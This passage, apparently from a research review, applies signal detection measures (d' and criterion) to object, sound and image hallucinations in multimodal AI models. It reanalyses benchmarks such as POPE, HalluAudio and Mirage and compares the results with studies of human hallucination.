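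Length would work exactly like a threshold only if models named objects in order of evidence, so that cutting a description short removed the doubtful ones. Zheng and colleagues tested how well an object's position in the text predicts whether it is invented. Invented objects tend to come later, with an AUROC of about 0.71 for three older models, but position is a poor guide to where to cut. A cut-off late enough to lose only 5% of LLaVA's real objects would remove only 4.3% of its invented ones.

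Length alone does not seem to cause the inventions. They appeared earlier in the description when the researchers cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, and also when they put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases the model had fewer recognisable things left to mention. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models produce complete-sounding answers by adding likely objects once they have used up the ones they recognise. The inventions are not random slips either, since about 70% of them appeared in more than one of the responses to five different prompts for the same image.

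A word limit therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of evidence. A model may be able to fill a hundred words about a crowded street with things it detects clearly, but it probably can't do the same for an empty corridor.

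## Fabricated sounds, and descriptions of inputs that were never supplied

Researchers can test for invented sounds as they test for invented objects, with recordings instead of photographs. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, built an audio version of POPE from AudioCaps, a set of captioned and labelled clips. They asked questions such as "Is there a sound of a dog?" in five wordings and chose the absent sounds by POPE's three rules. Each version had 15,110 questions about sounds in the clips and the same number about absent sounds.

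The researchers also had the same models write captions and compared these with captions from a program built only for captioning. As a baseline for the yes/no questions, they gave ChatGPT that program's caption and a transcript of any speech, and it answered from the text alone.

Most of the models matched the specialised program at captioning but did much worse than the baseline on the yes/no questions. Kuan and colleagues concluded that the models understand sounds but struggle to understand this kind of question. Converting the models' accuracies and yes-rates into hit and false-alarm rates suggests a simpler explanation for some of them.

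| System and absent sounds | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat, random | 0.650 | 0.843 | 0.993 | 0.693 | 1.95 | −1.48 |
| SALMONN-13B, random | 0.676 | 0.811 | 0.987 | 0.635 | 1.88 | −1.29 |
| SALMONN-13B, adversarial | 0.604 | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.784 | 1.62 | −1.60 |
| LTU-AS, random | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.595 | 0.561 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Captions + ChatGPT, random | 0.798 | 0.321 | 0.619 | 0.023 | 2.30 | +0.85 |
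| Captions + ChatGPT, adversarial | 0.707 | 0.412 | 0.619 | 0.205 | 1.13 | +0.26 |

SALMONN-13B answered "yes" for 78% of the adversarial lures and was ten percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Yet it was better at distinguishing present sounds from these lures, with a d' of 1.62 against 1.13. A neutral threshold would have raised its accuracy from 60% to about 79%. Its d' estimate is imprecise because the hit rate is close to 1 and is averaged over five wordings, but using the published recall instead of the yes-rate gives a higher d', about 1.8.

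The captions fit this account. GPT-4 judged 22% of the objects in SALMONN-13B's captions to be invented, compared with 25% for the specialised program. As with images, mentioning something unprompted seems to take more evidence than agreeing that it is there, so a model with a very liberal threshold for "yes" can still write respectable captions.

LTU-AS looks the least biased of the audio models in the table, with a yes-rate of 58%, but its d' is close to zero, so a stricter threshold would hardly help. GPT-4 judged 82% of the objects in LTU-AS's captions to be invented.

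### Newer audio models

*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 5,720 human-verified questions about speech, environmental sounds and music. Two sets of questions about environmental sounds resemble POPE. One has 260 questions about whether a clip contains a particular sound, and the other has 257 about a randomly chosen sound that does not match the clip. The paper doesn't state that every sound in the first set is present, but if they all are, accuracy on the first set is H and accuracy on the second is 1 − F.

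| Model | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.88 | 0.02 | 3.26 | +0.46 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.75 | −1.05 |
| MiMo-Audio | 0.72 | 0.05 | 2.25 | +0.55 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.42 | −0.97 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 | −1.59 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 | −1.52 |

Step-Audio-2 fabricated about eight times as often as MiMo-Audio, even though it discriminated better. Kimi-Audio answered "yes" about 94% of the time whether or not the sound was there. Its d' has a standard error of about 0.17, so it may have discriminated a little, but not much. This benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, which inflates both omissions and fabrications. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused so often that converting its scores would be meaningless.

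*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), the other large audio benchmark of 2026, uses open questions. A language model wrote 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips, and every question contains a trap. Half the questions concern the clip itself. One asks how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell, and another wrongly says that a speaker never mentions William. The other half concern outside knowledge, such as who recorded the clip and with which microphone, or what an invented reference book says about it.

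A language model then judged whether each reply made an unsupported claim, searching the web where necessary. It agreed with human annotators on 90.1% of a sample of replies, about four points less than the annotators agreed with one another. These are the percentages of replies with unsupported claims for three of the ten models:

| Model | Absent content assumed | Present content denied | Unknowable origin of the clip | False fact about the world | All questions |
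|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.6 | 44.0 | 1.4 | 54.6 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34.8 | 40.7 | 34.2 | 25.8 | 36.5 |
| MiMo-Audio | 90.9 | 50.6 | 49.3 | 82.8 | 74.8 |

The overall rate combines opposite errors. A model that counts the meows in the doorbell clip has fabricated a sound, while one that agrees that nobody mentions William has missed a name that was mentioned. Neither d' nor c can be calculated, because Soi and colleagues published no hit rates from neutral questions. The share of "William" questions answered correctly can't serve as a hit rate either, because these questions always contradict the clip, so a suggestible model would appear to discriminate poorly, as in DO-Bench.

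Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash have nearly the same overall rate but behave differently. Qwen2.5-Omni abstained on about three quarters of the knowledge questions about speech and environmental sounds, which helps to explain its 1.4% on questions about a clip's origin, where admitting ignorance is always safe. A model that never answered would score even better, and the benchmark does not measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered. Despite its frequent abstention, Qwen2.5-Omni was misled by false facts about the world twice as often as Gemini.

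All ten models made the most unsupported claims about music and the fewest about speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words are easier to check against a question's premise than musical structure is. Either weaker evidence about music or a more lenient threshold for musical claims would produce this pattern.

### Sentences from silence

An invented transcript can be harder to spot than an invented dog, because a reader who doesn't hear the recording has only the text. In 192 of the questions in HalluAudio, models are asked what the speaker says in a clip that contains no speech. Ten of the eleven models tested scored below 9% on these questions, and eight scored below 3%.

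For one clip, Phi-4-Multimodal produced "and subscribe for more videos!" and MiMo-Audio produced "Thank you for watching!" GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about rising university tuition. The first two are stock endings of online videos, so the models may have learned them from subtitles that continued after the speech ended. More generally, Zhao and colleagues attribute the invented text to the models falling back on likely language when the audio contains nothing to transcribe.

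The low scores overstate how often the models invented sentences, though. For the same clip, Kimi-Audio answered "I don't know" and Pengi answered "static", and neither reply counts as correct. The one high score, 99.93% for Llama-Omni2, is also doubtful. The model replied to this clip that it had no access to the recording, so it may have scored well by refusing rather than by noticing that nobody spoke. Human annotators who reviewed 1,000 replies to HalluAudio questions for Soi and colleagues found substantially fewer hallucinations than the benchmark's own scorer did, partly because that scorer penalises expressions of uncertainty.

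Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy, is poorly suited to detecting invented speech. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a recording with no speech. In a long recording with a few silent stretches, an invented sentence barely raises the rate because its few inserted words are divided by a large number of spoken ones.

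Dedicated transcription systems can also add words that nobody said. Kuan and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's widely used transcriber, on 489 noisy recordings of conversation and found that 24% of its transcripts contained at least one noun that was not in the reference transcript. That figure includes misheard words. All the recordings contained speech, and HalluAudio did not test Whisper on silence either.

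HalluAudio supplies only the no-speech trials of a detection test. Calculating d' would also require measuring how often the model attempts a transcript when someone does speak.

### When one sense leads the other astray

Video gives a model two sources of evidence, images and sound, which can conflict. A dog on screen may be silent, and a bird may sing out of view. In *AVHBench*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a visible object was making a sound and whether an audible object was visible. For each question, half of the correct answers were "yes". They used 1,106 real videos and 1,030 with the soundtrack swapped for another video's. They then repeated the questions with only the relevant input, images or sound.

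The results for PandaGPT, a 2023 model, were as follows:

| Question and input | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it making a sound? Sound and picture | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 | −0.74 |
| Is it making a sound? Sound only | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.81 | −0.49 |
| Is it visible? Sound and picture | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.98 |
| Is it visible? Picture only | 0.89 | 0.59 | 1.00 | −0.73 |

When PandaGPT could see the video, it reported more sounds that weren't there, but it also detected more real ones. Its d' fell by only 0.06, less than one standard error. The objects in these questions are all on screen, whether they are noisy or silent, so the picture adds support for "yes" in both cases. Both distributions move towards "yes" while the threshold stays fixed, so the measured criterion becomes more liberal and discrimination stays nearly the same.

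Sound had a worse effect on PandaGPT's reports of what was visible. With the soundtrack, F rose from 0.59 to 0.74 and d' fell from 1.00 to 0.69, a drop of roughly 2.4 standard errors. The extra fabrications therefore came from both a more liberal criterion and worse discrimination.

Video-LLaMA is a more extreme case. It had a d' of 0.84 from sound alone, but once it also received the picture, it answered "yes" to almost every question about sound. LTU, an audio-only model, reached 1.03 on those questions, and PLLaVA, a video-only model, reached 1.85 on the questions about what was visible. Kim and colleagues conclude that audio-visual models have trouble handling the two signals together. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't tell from these results how current models behave.

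### Questions about an image that nobody attached

In the limiting case, the model receives no signal at all. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) began by testing models on Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with no images attached. The questions cover 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and the models received no warning that anything was missing. GPT-5 checked each answer, which counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

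The models were the leading ones of late 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out the Texas licence plate "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify a planet or other celestial object, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and GPT-4.1 Saturn.

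When Asadi and colleagues added a standard evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the fabrication rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence to use, even though it sounds like a safeguard. In the companies' own chat applications, models reported the missing image more often, until the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the message. That line gives the model false evidence of an image as well as a nudge to describe one, so the resulting fabrications don't come purely from a looser threshold.

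The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent image, including chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and pictures of skin moles, 200 times each. It diagnosed a disease more often than it answered "normal" or refused to diagnose, although those two were among the most common single outcomes. Heart attacks, melanomas and other cancers appeared often. The experiment shows which answers the model tends to give without an image. It doesn't show how often patients would receive such a diagnosis after a failed upload, because it tested only one model and used a message that falsely announced an attachment.

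Confident answers given without an image can be correct. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without the images and 65.5% with them. Asadi and colleagues would report this as 67% of its accuracy surviving without the images. But random guessing would earn 20%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the share to 52%, so the text of the questions still explains about half of the model's advantage over chance.

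When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories of three benchmarks. They interpret this as the model answering more conservatively, relying on obvious clues in the question and ignoring subtler patterns. This is plausible, but the experiment measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not willingness to describe an absent image, so it doesn't show that c became more positive.

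### A false-alarm rate without d'

On every Phantom-0 trial the image is absent, so a confident description is always a false alarm. The hit rate would come from asking the same questions with images attached and counting how often the model answers as though it can see them. Without it, a false-alarm rate of 0.60 is compatible with almost any d':

| H, if measured | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
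| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.80 | −1.15 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 2.84 | −1.67 |

In the top row, the model cannot detect whether it has received an image. In the bottom row, it detects this very well but usually answers even when the image is missing.

The top row is unlikely because an attached photograph adds a block of image tokens to the sequence, while a missing one adds none. The evidence for a dog in a blurry photograph is noisy, but the difference between some image tokens and none is clear. The model may still have learned to answer image questions without using this information, because in training a question about an image would nearly always come with one.

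### Telling an unsupported answer from a supported one

Useless images, such as a black frame or another patient's scan, may be a more common problem than missing ones. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. The pairs were split equally among those with the right image, an unrelated image of the same general kind, an image of a different kind, and a black image.

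Their published "mirage rate" divides wrongly accepted images by all the pairs, a quarter of which contain the right image, so it must be multiplied by 4/3 to give the false-alarm rate. They also tried a structured prompt that asked the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answering. The published accuracy for that prompt sets a lower limit on the hit rate. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 87.8% of the pairs correctly and wrongly accepted images in another 11.5%, leaving 0.7% for all other errors. Even if all of those errors were rejections of the right image, it would have rejected only 2.8% of the right images, so its hit rate was at least 97.2%.

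| Model | F, ordinary prompt | F, structured prompt | H, structured prompt | d', structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.76 | 0.15 | at least 0.97 | at least 2.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.92 | 0.16 | at least 0.98 | at least 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.24 | at least 0.98 | at least 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.98 | 0.13 | at least 0.94 | at least 2.7 |

These models are quite good at recognising an unsuitable image when asked to check, but under an ordinary prompt they usually answer anyway. The structured prompt asks for a classification, which may make the model examine the image more carefully as well as raise its threshold for answering. It didn't help BLIP-2, a small model from 2023, which classified every image as related, including the black ones.

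Some of the false alarms are debatable. If the question is "Is there a fracture?" and the image is the wrong patient's X-ray, the model can answer correctly about that X-ray but cannot detect the mix-up. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that some unrelated images of the same kind may fit the question, so the false-alarm rates are probably too high. The test includes newer models than Phantom-0, though stronger ones have appeared since. Black or mismatched images are also not the same as missing ones.

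The researchers also compared ways of detecting an unsupported answer, using the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differed gave an AUROC of 0.61, and rephrasing the question gave 0.55. Apparently the model's answers about an irrelevant image are almost as consistent as those about the right one. Asking the model to classify the image gave 0.82. A readout trained on the model's activations reached 0.90, though this fell to 0.81 with an untuned layer. The methods ran on different subsets of the data, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.90 is large enough to show that the activations held much more information about whether the image fitted the question than the variation in the answers did.

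The best method without access to the model's activations was a separate program, with an AUROC of 0.92. It scores how well the question matches parts of the image, then combines that score with simple pixel statistics and the model's own classification. Such a program can work with closed models, whereas an internal readout needs access to the activations and separate training for each model.

A harder case is an answer that ignores a suitable image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers matched and had similar wording, and as grounded if the model said it couldn't answer without the image.

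Questions were rephrased until the same image produced one answer of each type, so that a readout could not rely on the subject of the question. On radiology questions, simple readouts of the activations then separated the two types with 72% to 75% accuracy (chance was 50%). A classifier given only the text of the answers reached 59% to 62%.

Accuracy rose to 96% or 97% when the readout used the difference between activations with and without the image. This result is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the two runs. If removing the image barely changes the answer, it is not surprising that it changes the activations less too. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirage-like answers come from patterns in the text and others from a false image that the model constructs internally. They found the difference between mirage-like and grounded answers only in the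 language model, which processes the image and question together, and not in the vision encoder or the projector.

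## What a measured criterion can mean

Three imaginary systems take the same test and reach the same rates in different ways. The questions have the form "Is there a bicycle in this photograph?" Every object asked about is typical of its scene, and half of the objects are present. Each system reports 93% of the present objects and 31% of the absent ones, as model A does, so each has a d' of 1.97 and a c of −0.49.

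The loose-threshold system has ordinary evidence and says "yes" on too little of it. Its threshold lies 0.49 standard deviations below the midpoint.

The scene-driven system has its threshold at the midpoint, but its evidence is 0.49 higher for objects typical of the scene and 0.49 lower for objects that are out of place, whether or not they are present.

The yes-biased system weighs the photograph fairly, then adds 0.49 in favour of the word "yes", whatever the question was.

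The hit and false-alarm rates are not enough to distinguish these systems. If the evidence for present and absent items has means μ₁ and μ₀ and the threshold is t, then z(H) = μ₁ − t and z(F) = μ₀ − t. Adding 0.49 to both means has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.49, and a bonus for "yes" also adds the same constant to both z(H) and z(F).

The difference matters when someone tries to fix the problem. Raising the threshold by 0.49 corrects the loose-threshold system for every kind of object, as it did for model A. The scene-driven system improves just as much on typical objects, but its hit rate for out-of-place ones, such as a bicycle in a kitchen, drops from 0.69 to 0.50.

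### Perceptual bias and response bias

Psychologists have often interpreted a change in c as a change in how people decide, and a change in d' as a change in what they perceive. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) showed that a change in perception can also shift c. They simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. The simulated observers judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm), always using a cut-off of 6 cm. The tails altered only the perceived length of the line, yet in the usual analysis they changed c but not d'.

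A real illusion behaves the same way. When people hear two beeps, they tend to see a single flash as two. Witt and colleagues calculated both measures from published accuracy scores for trials with one beep and with two. d' was similar, at about 0.83 and 0.73, but c went from roughly +0.6 to −1.0. These c values include the usual minus sign and division by two, which their formula leaves out. Other experiments had already provided good evidence that people really do see the second flash.

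A change in d' can be evidence of a perceptual effect, but a change in c is not evidence against one. For a multimodal model, "perceptual" has to mean anything that alters the evidence for the particular thing being asked about. That includes the language model's prior that kitchens contain refrigerators, so a perceptual bias in this sense doesn't have to come from the vision encoder.

### The precedent of human hallucination

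Psychologists who study hallucinations in people have worked with this ambiguity for forty years. In 1985, Bentall and Slade gave a listening task to students who had scored high or low on a questionnaire about predisposition to hallucinate, and then to patients with schizophrenia who did or did not hallucinate. In both experiments, the groups differed in bias but not in sensitivity. *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, 1991) explains why this result was expected. If people who hallucinate tend to mistake events in their own minds for external ones, they should report external stimuli too readily but tell signal from noise just as well as other people.

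Tsakanikos and Reed (2005) pointed out that such participants might instead be more willing to say "yes" when unsure, without having heard anything.

The bias itself has held up fairly well. Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus (2026), in *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies*, pooled 15 studies in which a total of 1,391 participants listened for a faint voice in noise. The table gives the differences associated with hallucinations as Hedges' g, in standard deviations. A negative g for response bias means a more liberal criterion.

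| Group | Response bias, g (95% interval) | Discrimination, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (5 studies, 210 people) | −0.88 (−1.58 to −0.17) | +0.37 (0.00 to 0.75) |
| Nonclinical (10 studies, 1,181 people) | −0.43 (−0.74 to −0.11) | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.07) |
| All response-bias results | −0.56 (−0.84 to −0.28) | |

People prone to hallucinate had a more liberal criterion in both groups. Only the nonclinical group showed a loss of discrimination, and it was small. But the studies vary so much that the researchers estimate a new one could plausibly find anything from a very large liberal bias (−1.40) to a small bias in the other direction (+0.27). Averaging 15 measured criteria also can't show whether the participants heard voices or just reported them when unsure.

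*Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* (Pokorny, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 800 adolescents and young adults, many at heightened risk of psychosis. Participants looked at upside-down faces reduced to black and white patches and listened to heavily filtered speech. Those who reported more faces also tended to report more speech (a correlation of 0.33), and a score combining the two correlated with symptoms such as unusual perceptions and suspiciousness (0.23).

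After every "yes" to a face, the participants had to say whether it was a man or a woman, and an adult or a child. Someone who had pressed "yes" without seeing a face would have to guess. Pokorny and colleagues still found a link between face reports and symptoms after controlling for the share of these answers that were right, which suggests that the extra reports were at least partly perceptual, though they say they cannot rule out response bias. A larger problem is that every image contained a face and every clip contained speech, so the extra reports were hits. On their own, they could even mean that people at risk were better at detecting degraded faces.

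Questions about detail can be useful for models too. If a new prompt raises the hit rate for bicycles, and the model also gets the colours of the newly reported bicycles right, the evidence has probably improved. If its accuracy on those colours is no better than chance, the threshold has probably moved. The detail must be one that the model can't infer from the scene, unlike the colour of a fire engine. Merely giving a detail doesn't show that the model saw the object, since Gemini 3 Pro gave a full licence plate number for a picture that did not exist. This test also wouldn't separate the three imaginary systems, because they say "yes" to exactly the same items on typical objects.

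### Reversed wording

Other changes to the test do separate them. The table shows what each system would do. For the reversed question, "Is the bicycle missing from this photograph?", a "no" counts as a report that the bicycle is there.

| Test | Loose threshold | Scene-driven | Yes-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typical objects | H 0.93, F 0.31 | H 0.93, F 0.31 | H 0.93, F 0.31 |
| Plain question, out-of-place objects | H 0.93, F 0.31 | H 0.69, F 0.07 | H 0.93, F 0.31 |
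| Reversed question, typical objects | H 0.93, F 0.31 | H 0.93, F 0.31 | H 0.69, F 0.07 |
| Choice between two photographs, object typical of both | 92% correct | 92% correct | 92% correct |
| Choice between two photographs, object present where it is out of place and absent where it is typical | 92% correct | 76% correct | 92% correct |

Reversing the question changes the yes-biased system from a liberal observer to a conservative one, with c going from −0.49 to +0.49. The average of the two values, here zero, is the part of the criterion due to the threshold or the evidence. Half the difference between them is the part due to bias toward a word.

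Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this method to text-only language models. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions about whether using a given tool would be wise in a given situation. A humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one, so a model has to understand both the situation and the tool. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to +3 by how much closer the tool would bring things to normal, and the right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero. The criterion is the score at which a model's fitted yes-rate reaches one half. A positive value is conservative, as with c, but the units are different.

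Of the 21 models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could determine well with reasoning switched off, 18 were conservative. They then tried three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", on 16 models. These are four of the results:

| Model | Criterion, plain wording | Part due to the threshold | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
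| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

(Values beyond 3 lie outside the range of the scores, so only their sign and rough size mean much.)

Qwen3.5-27B and phi-4 both appear reluctant to approve of tools, but only phi-4's reluctance is about the tools themselves. It tends to say both that using a tool is not wise and that it would be a mistake, while Qwen3.5-27B mostly answers "No" to both versions of the question. In four of the 16 models, the preference for "No" accounted for essentially the whole criterion. The other twelve stayed conservative without it, although the reversed wordings gave mixed or unusable results for five of them.

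These judgments were about tools and came from text models, which preferred "No", so they don't explain why so many multimodal models lean towards "yes" on questions about objects and sounds. But they show that a preference for one word can be large enough to look like a strict threshold, and presumably a loose one too. A negated question may also be harder to understand, so anyone who tries this with images should check that d' is similar under both wordings before comparing the criteria.

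### Forced choice

Instead of asking whether one photograph contains a bicycle, an experimenter can show two and ask which one does. An observer without a preference for either position picks the photograph with more evidence, and no threshold enters into it. The share of correct choices is therefore the same as the AUROC:

**proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)**

All three imaginary systems get 92% right when a bicycle would be equally typical of both photographs, because a preference for "yes" doesn't affect the result and an equal bonus for both photographs cancels out.

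The bonus no longer cancels when the real bicycle is in a kitchen and the other photograph shows an empty bicycle rack. It shifts the scene-driven system's evidence by 0.98 towards the wrong photograph, and the system's score falls to 76%. The other two systems stay at 92%.

The varied scenes are essential. In *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) point out that a monkey's bias in a forced-choice task could come from perception or from the decision, and that a single task under a single condition cannot show which. They separated the two by mixing trials with different moving backgrounds, which bias the perceived direction of a target in different ways. A model may also prefer whichever image comes first, so each pair should appear in both orders.

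A forced choice is comparable with a yes/no test only if the absent items are the same. Cacioli gave three text models general-knowledge questions with four options, using a version of the formula for four alternatives, and compared the results with an analysis based on how probable each model found its own free answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the right option 97.5% of the time, for a d' of 3.31, but its free answers gave only about 1.4. (With unequal variances, Cacioli used a closely related measure for the free answers.)

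The choice of wrong answers probably explains much of the gap. When the wrong answers were the models' own, the models assigned them about the same probability as the correct answers, and discrimination was near zero. When the wrong answers were drawn at random, discrimination was between 1.7 and 3.4. A model's own mistakes are the strongest lures, and wrong answers from another source will usually be weaker. With images, a forced-choice test built from random absent objects could likewise make a model's discrimination look much better than it is for the objects the model tends to invent.

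### An expectation attached to each item

The scene-driven system can look biased or undiscriminating depending on how a researcher assembles the test. Its threshold is the same in every row of this table:

| Present objects | Absent objects | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Out of place | Out of place | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | +0.49 |
| Half of each | Half of each | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
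| Out of place | Typical | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Typical | Out of place | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.95 | 0.00 |

Within one kind of object, the expectation adds the same amount to present and absent items, so its effect looks like a shift of the criterion. In a mixed set, it adds different amounts to different items. This spreads out the two distributions and increases their overlap, so the effect looks like lost discrimination, while the two biases cancel and c is zero. Using recorded answer scores doesn't remove the problem, because the AUROC in the mixed set also falls, from 0.92 to 0.89.

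The last two rows are more extreme. DO-Bench follows the pattern of the fourth row, and POPE with random absent objects comes closer to the fifth. With its vision and threshold unchanged, the same system would have a d' of 1 on one test and 3 on the other. Researchers can guard against this by calculating d' and c separately for typical and out-of-place objects, which requires present and absent examples of both.

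A model's criterion on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its criterion on another. Dong and colleagues compared 18 models' results on FLIPACT with their results on four other tests of whether to act, for instance by calling a software tool or answering a question without asking for more information. Sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated with sensitivity on three of the four tests, at 0.67 to 0.70. For the criterion, the correlations were −0.02, −0.01, 0.19 and 0.51, and the last depended on just three models. Each benchmark measures c from the midpoint of its own items, so c has no common zero across benchmarks.

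FLIPACT's rule was meant to supply a common scale. It worked only in part, because the models responded to whether a tool would help or harm but hardly at all to how much. In 9 of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached one half, so the criterion for those models is a point on the fitted curve rather than in the data. For images, a physical property such as an object's size or contrast might provide a common scale, but it would still have to predict how the models respond.

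### Stated base rates

People report something more readily when they learn that it is common. Telling a model how often the answer is "present" is therefore a way to move its threshold, and d' should stay the same. This tests whether c can change without d' changing in a given model. It can't distinguish between the three imaginary systems, because each could respond to such a statement.

In text models, changing the stated base rate mostly shifts the criterion, c, and has little consistent effect on sensitivity, d'. Laubrock told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of a set of German texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI", and by 1.19 on average across all 72. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so c could not move. The average change in d' was 0.14, in no consistent direction. In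 the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a clean test, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in three.

The size of the shift was less sensible. For an ideal observer who believes the statement, the log-odds of every answer should rise by the change in the prior log-odds:

**ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77**

Before assistant training, the six models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. Afterwards, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93, up to four times as far as they should have. This was partly because the trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Wording also mattered, since the shift for Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

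Some manipulations moved the criterion even though they contained no information. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 on average. Before assistant training, OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the short chat messages as AI-written under one order and none under the other. A published c therefore describes a model together with its prompt, including the order of the options.

Telling a model to be careful seems to move the threshold less well than giving it a number. Cacioli tried cautious and liberal system prompts on text models and found no graded shift. The cautious prompt made two assistant models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions, moved the criterion by 0.11 at most, and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. Such a prompt may change how the model works on the question as well as how much evidence it requires.

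### When the scoring program is biased

A liberal criterion can also come from outside the model. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* describes a program that decides between "yes" and "no" by comparing the model's scores for the lower-case tokens without a leading space. In 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either token and always answered with the capitalised words preceded by a space.

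On the adversarial split, this rule turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". The auditors then read the same answers with a list of eight tokens that includes the forms the model uses.

| How the program reads the answer | H | F | Yes-rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.58 | −0.95 |
| Eight tokens | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.95 | +0.19 |

Changing the scoring rule makes a slightly conservative model look very liberal, although its answers are the same. The errors were larger with other models. When LLaVA-1.5's token IDs were used on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which has a different vocabulary, the two-token rule gave the score of a model that always says "yes", and the eight-token rule gave the score of a model that never correctly says "yes". Reading the generated text can also mislead, since a simple search for the first "yes" or "no" made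 InstructBLIP look as though it always said "yes".

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* surveyed six papers that report improvements on POPE, and none of them states how it read the answers. This doesn't show that any of their results are wrong, but a liberal c calculated from a published table is weak evidence about a model unless the paper explains which tokens it counted as "yes" and how, or compares several models with a method that works for all of them.

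### Unequal variances and temperature

The formula for c assumes that the evidence varies equally for present and absent items. In Cacioli's text models, the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones, especially in the two assistant models. The assistant models' slopes were 0.54 to 0.63 at the ordinary sampling setting, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for the base model and about 0.8 in human recognition memory. Cacioli suggests that the evidence for correct answers ranges from very strong to very weak, while the evidence for wrong answers is consistently middling. Something similar could easily hold for objects, since a dog in an image may fill the frame or be a few pixels behind a fence.

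When the variances are unequal, a c of zero no longer indicates an unbiased observer. In the earlier example, absent items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while present items have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. On a balanced test, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is about 1.24, where the two curves cross. The hit rate there is 0.65 and the false-alarm rate is 0.11, so c is +0.43. This value would usually be interpreted as too conservative, but loosening the threshold would lower accuracy. Small positive values of c are therefore poor evidence that a model is withholding reports it should make.

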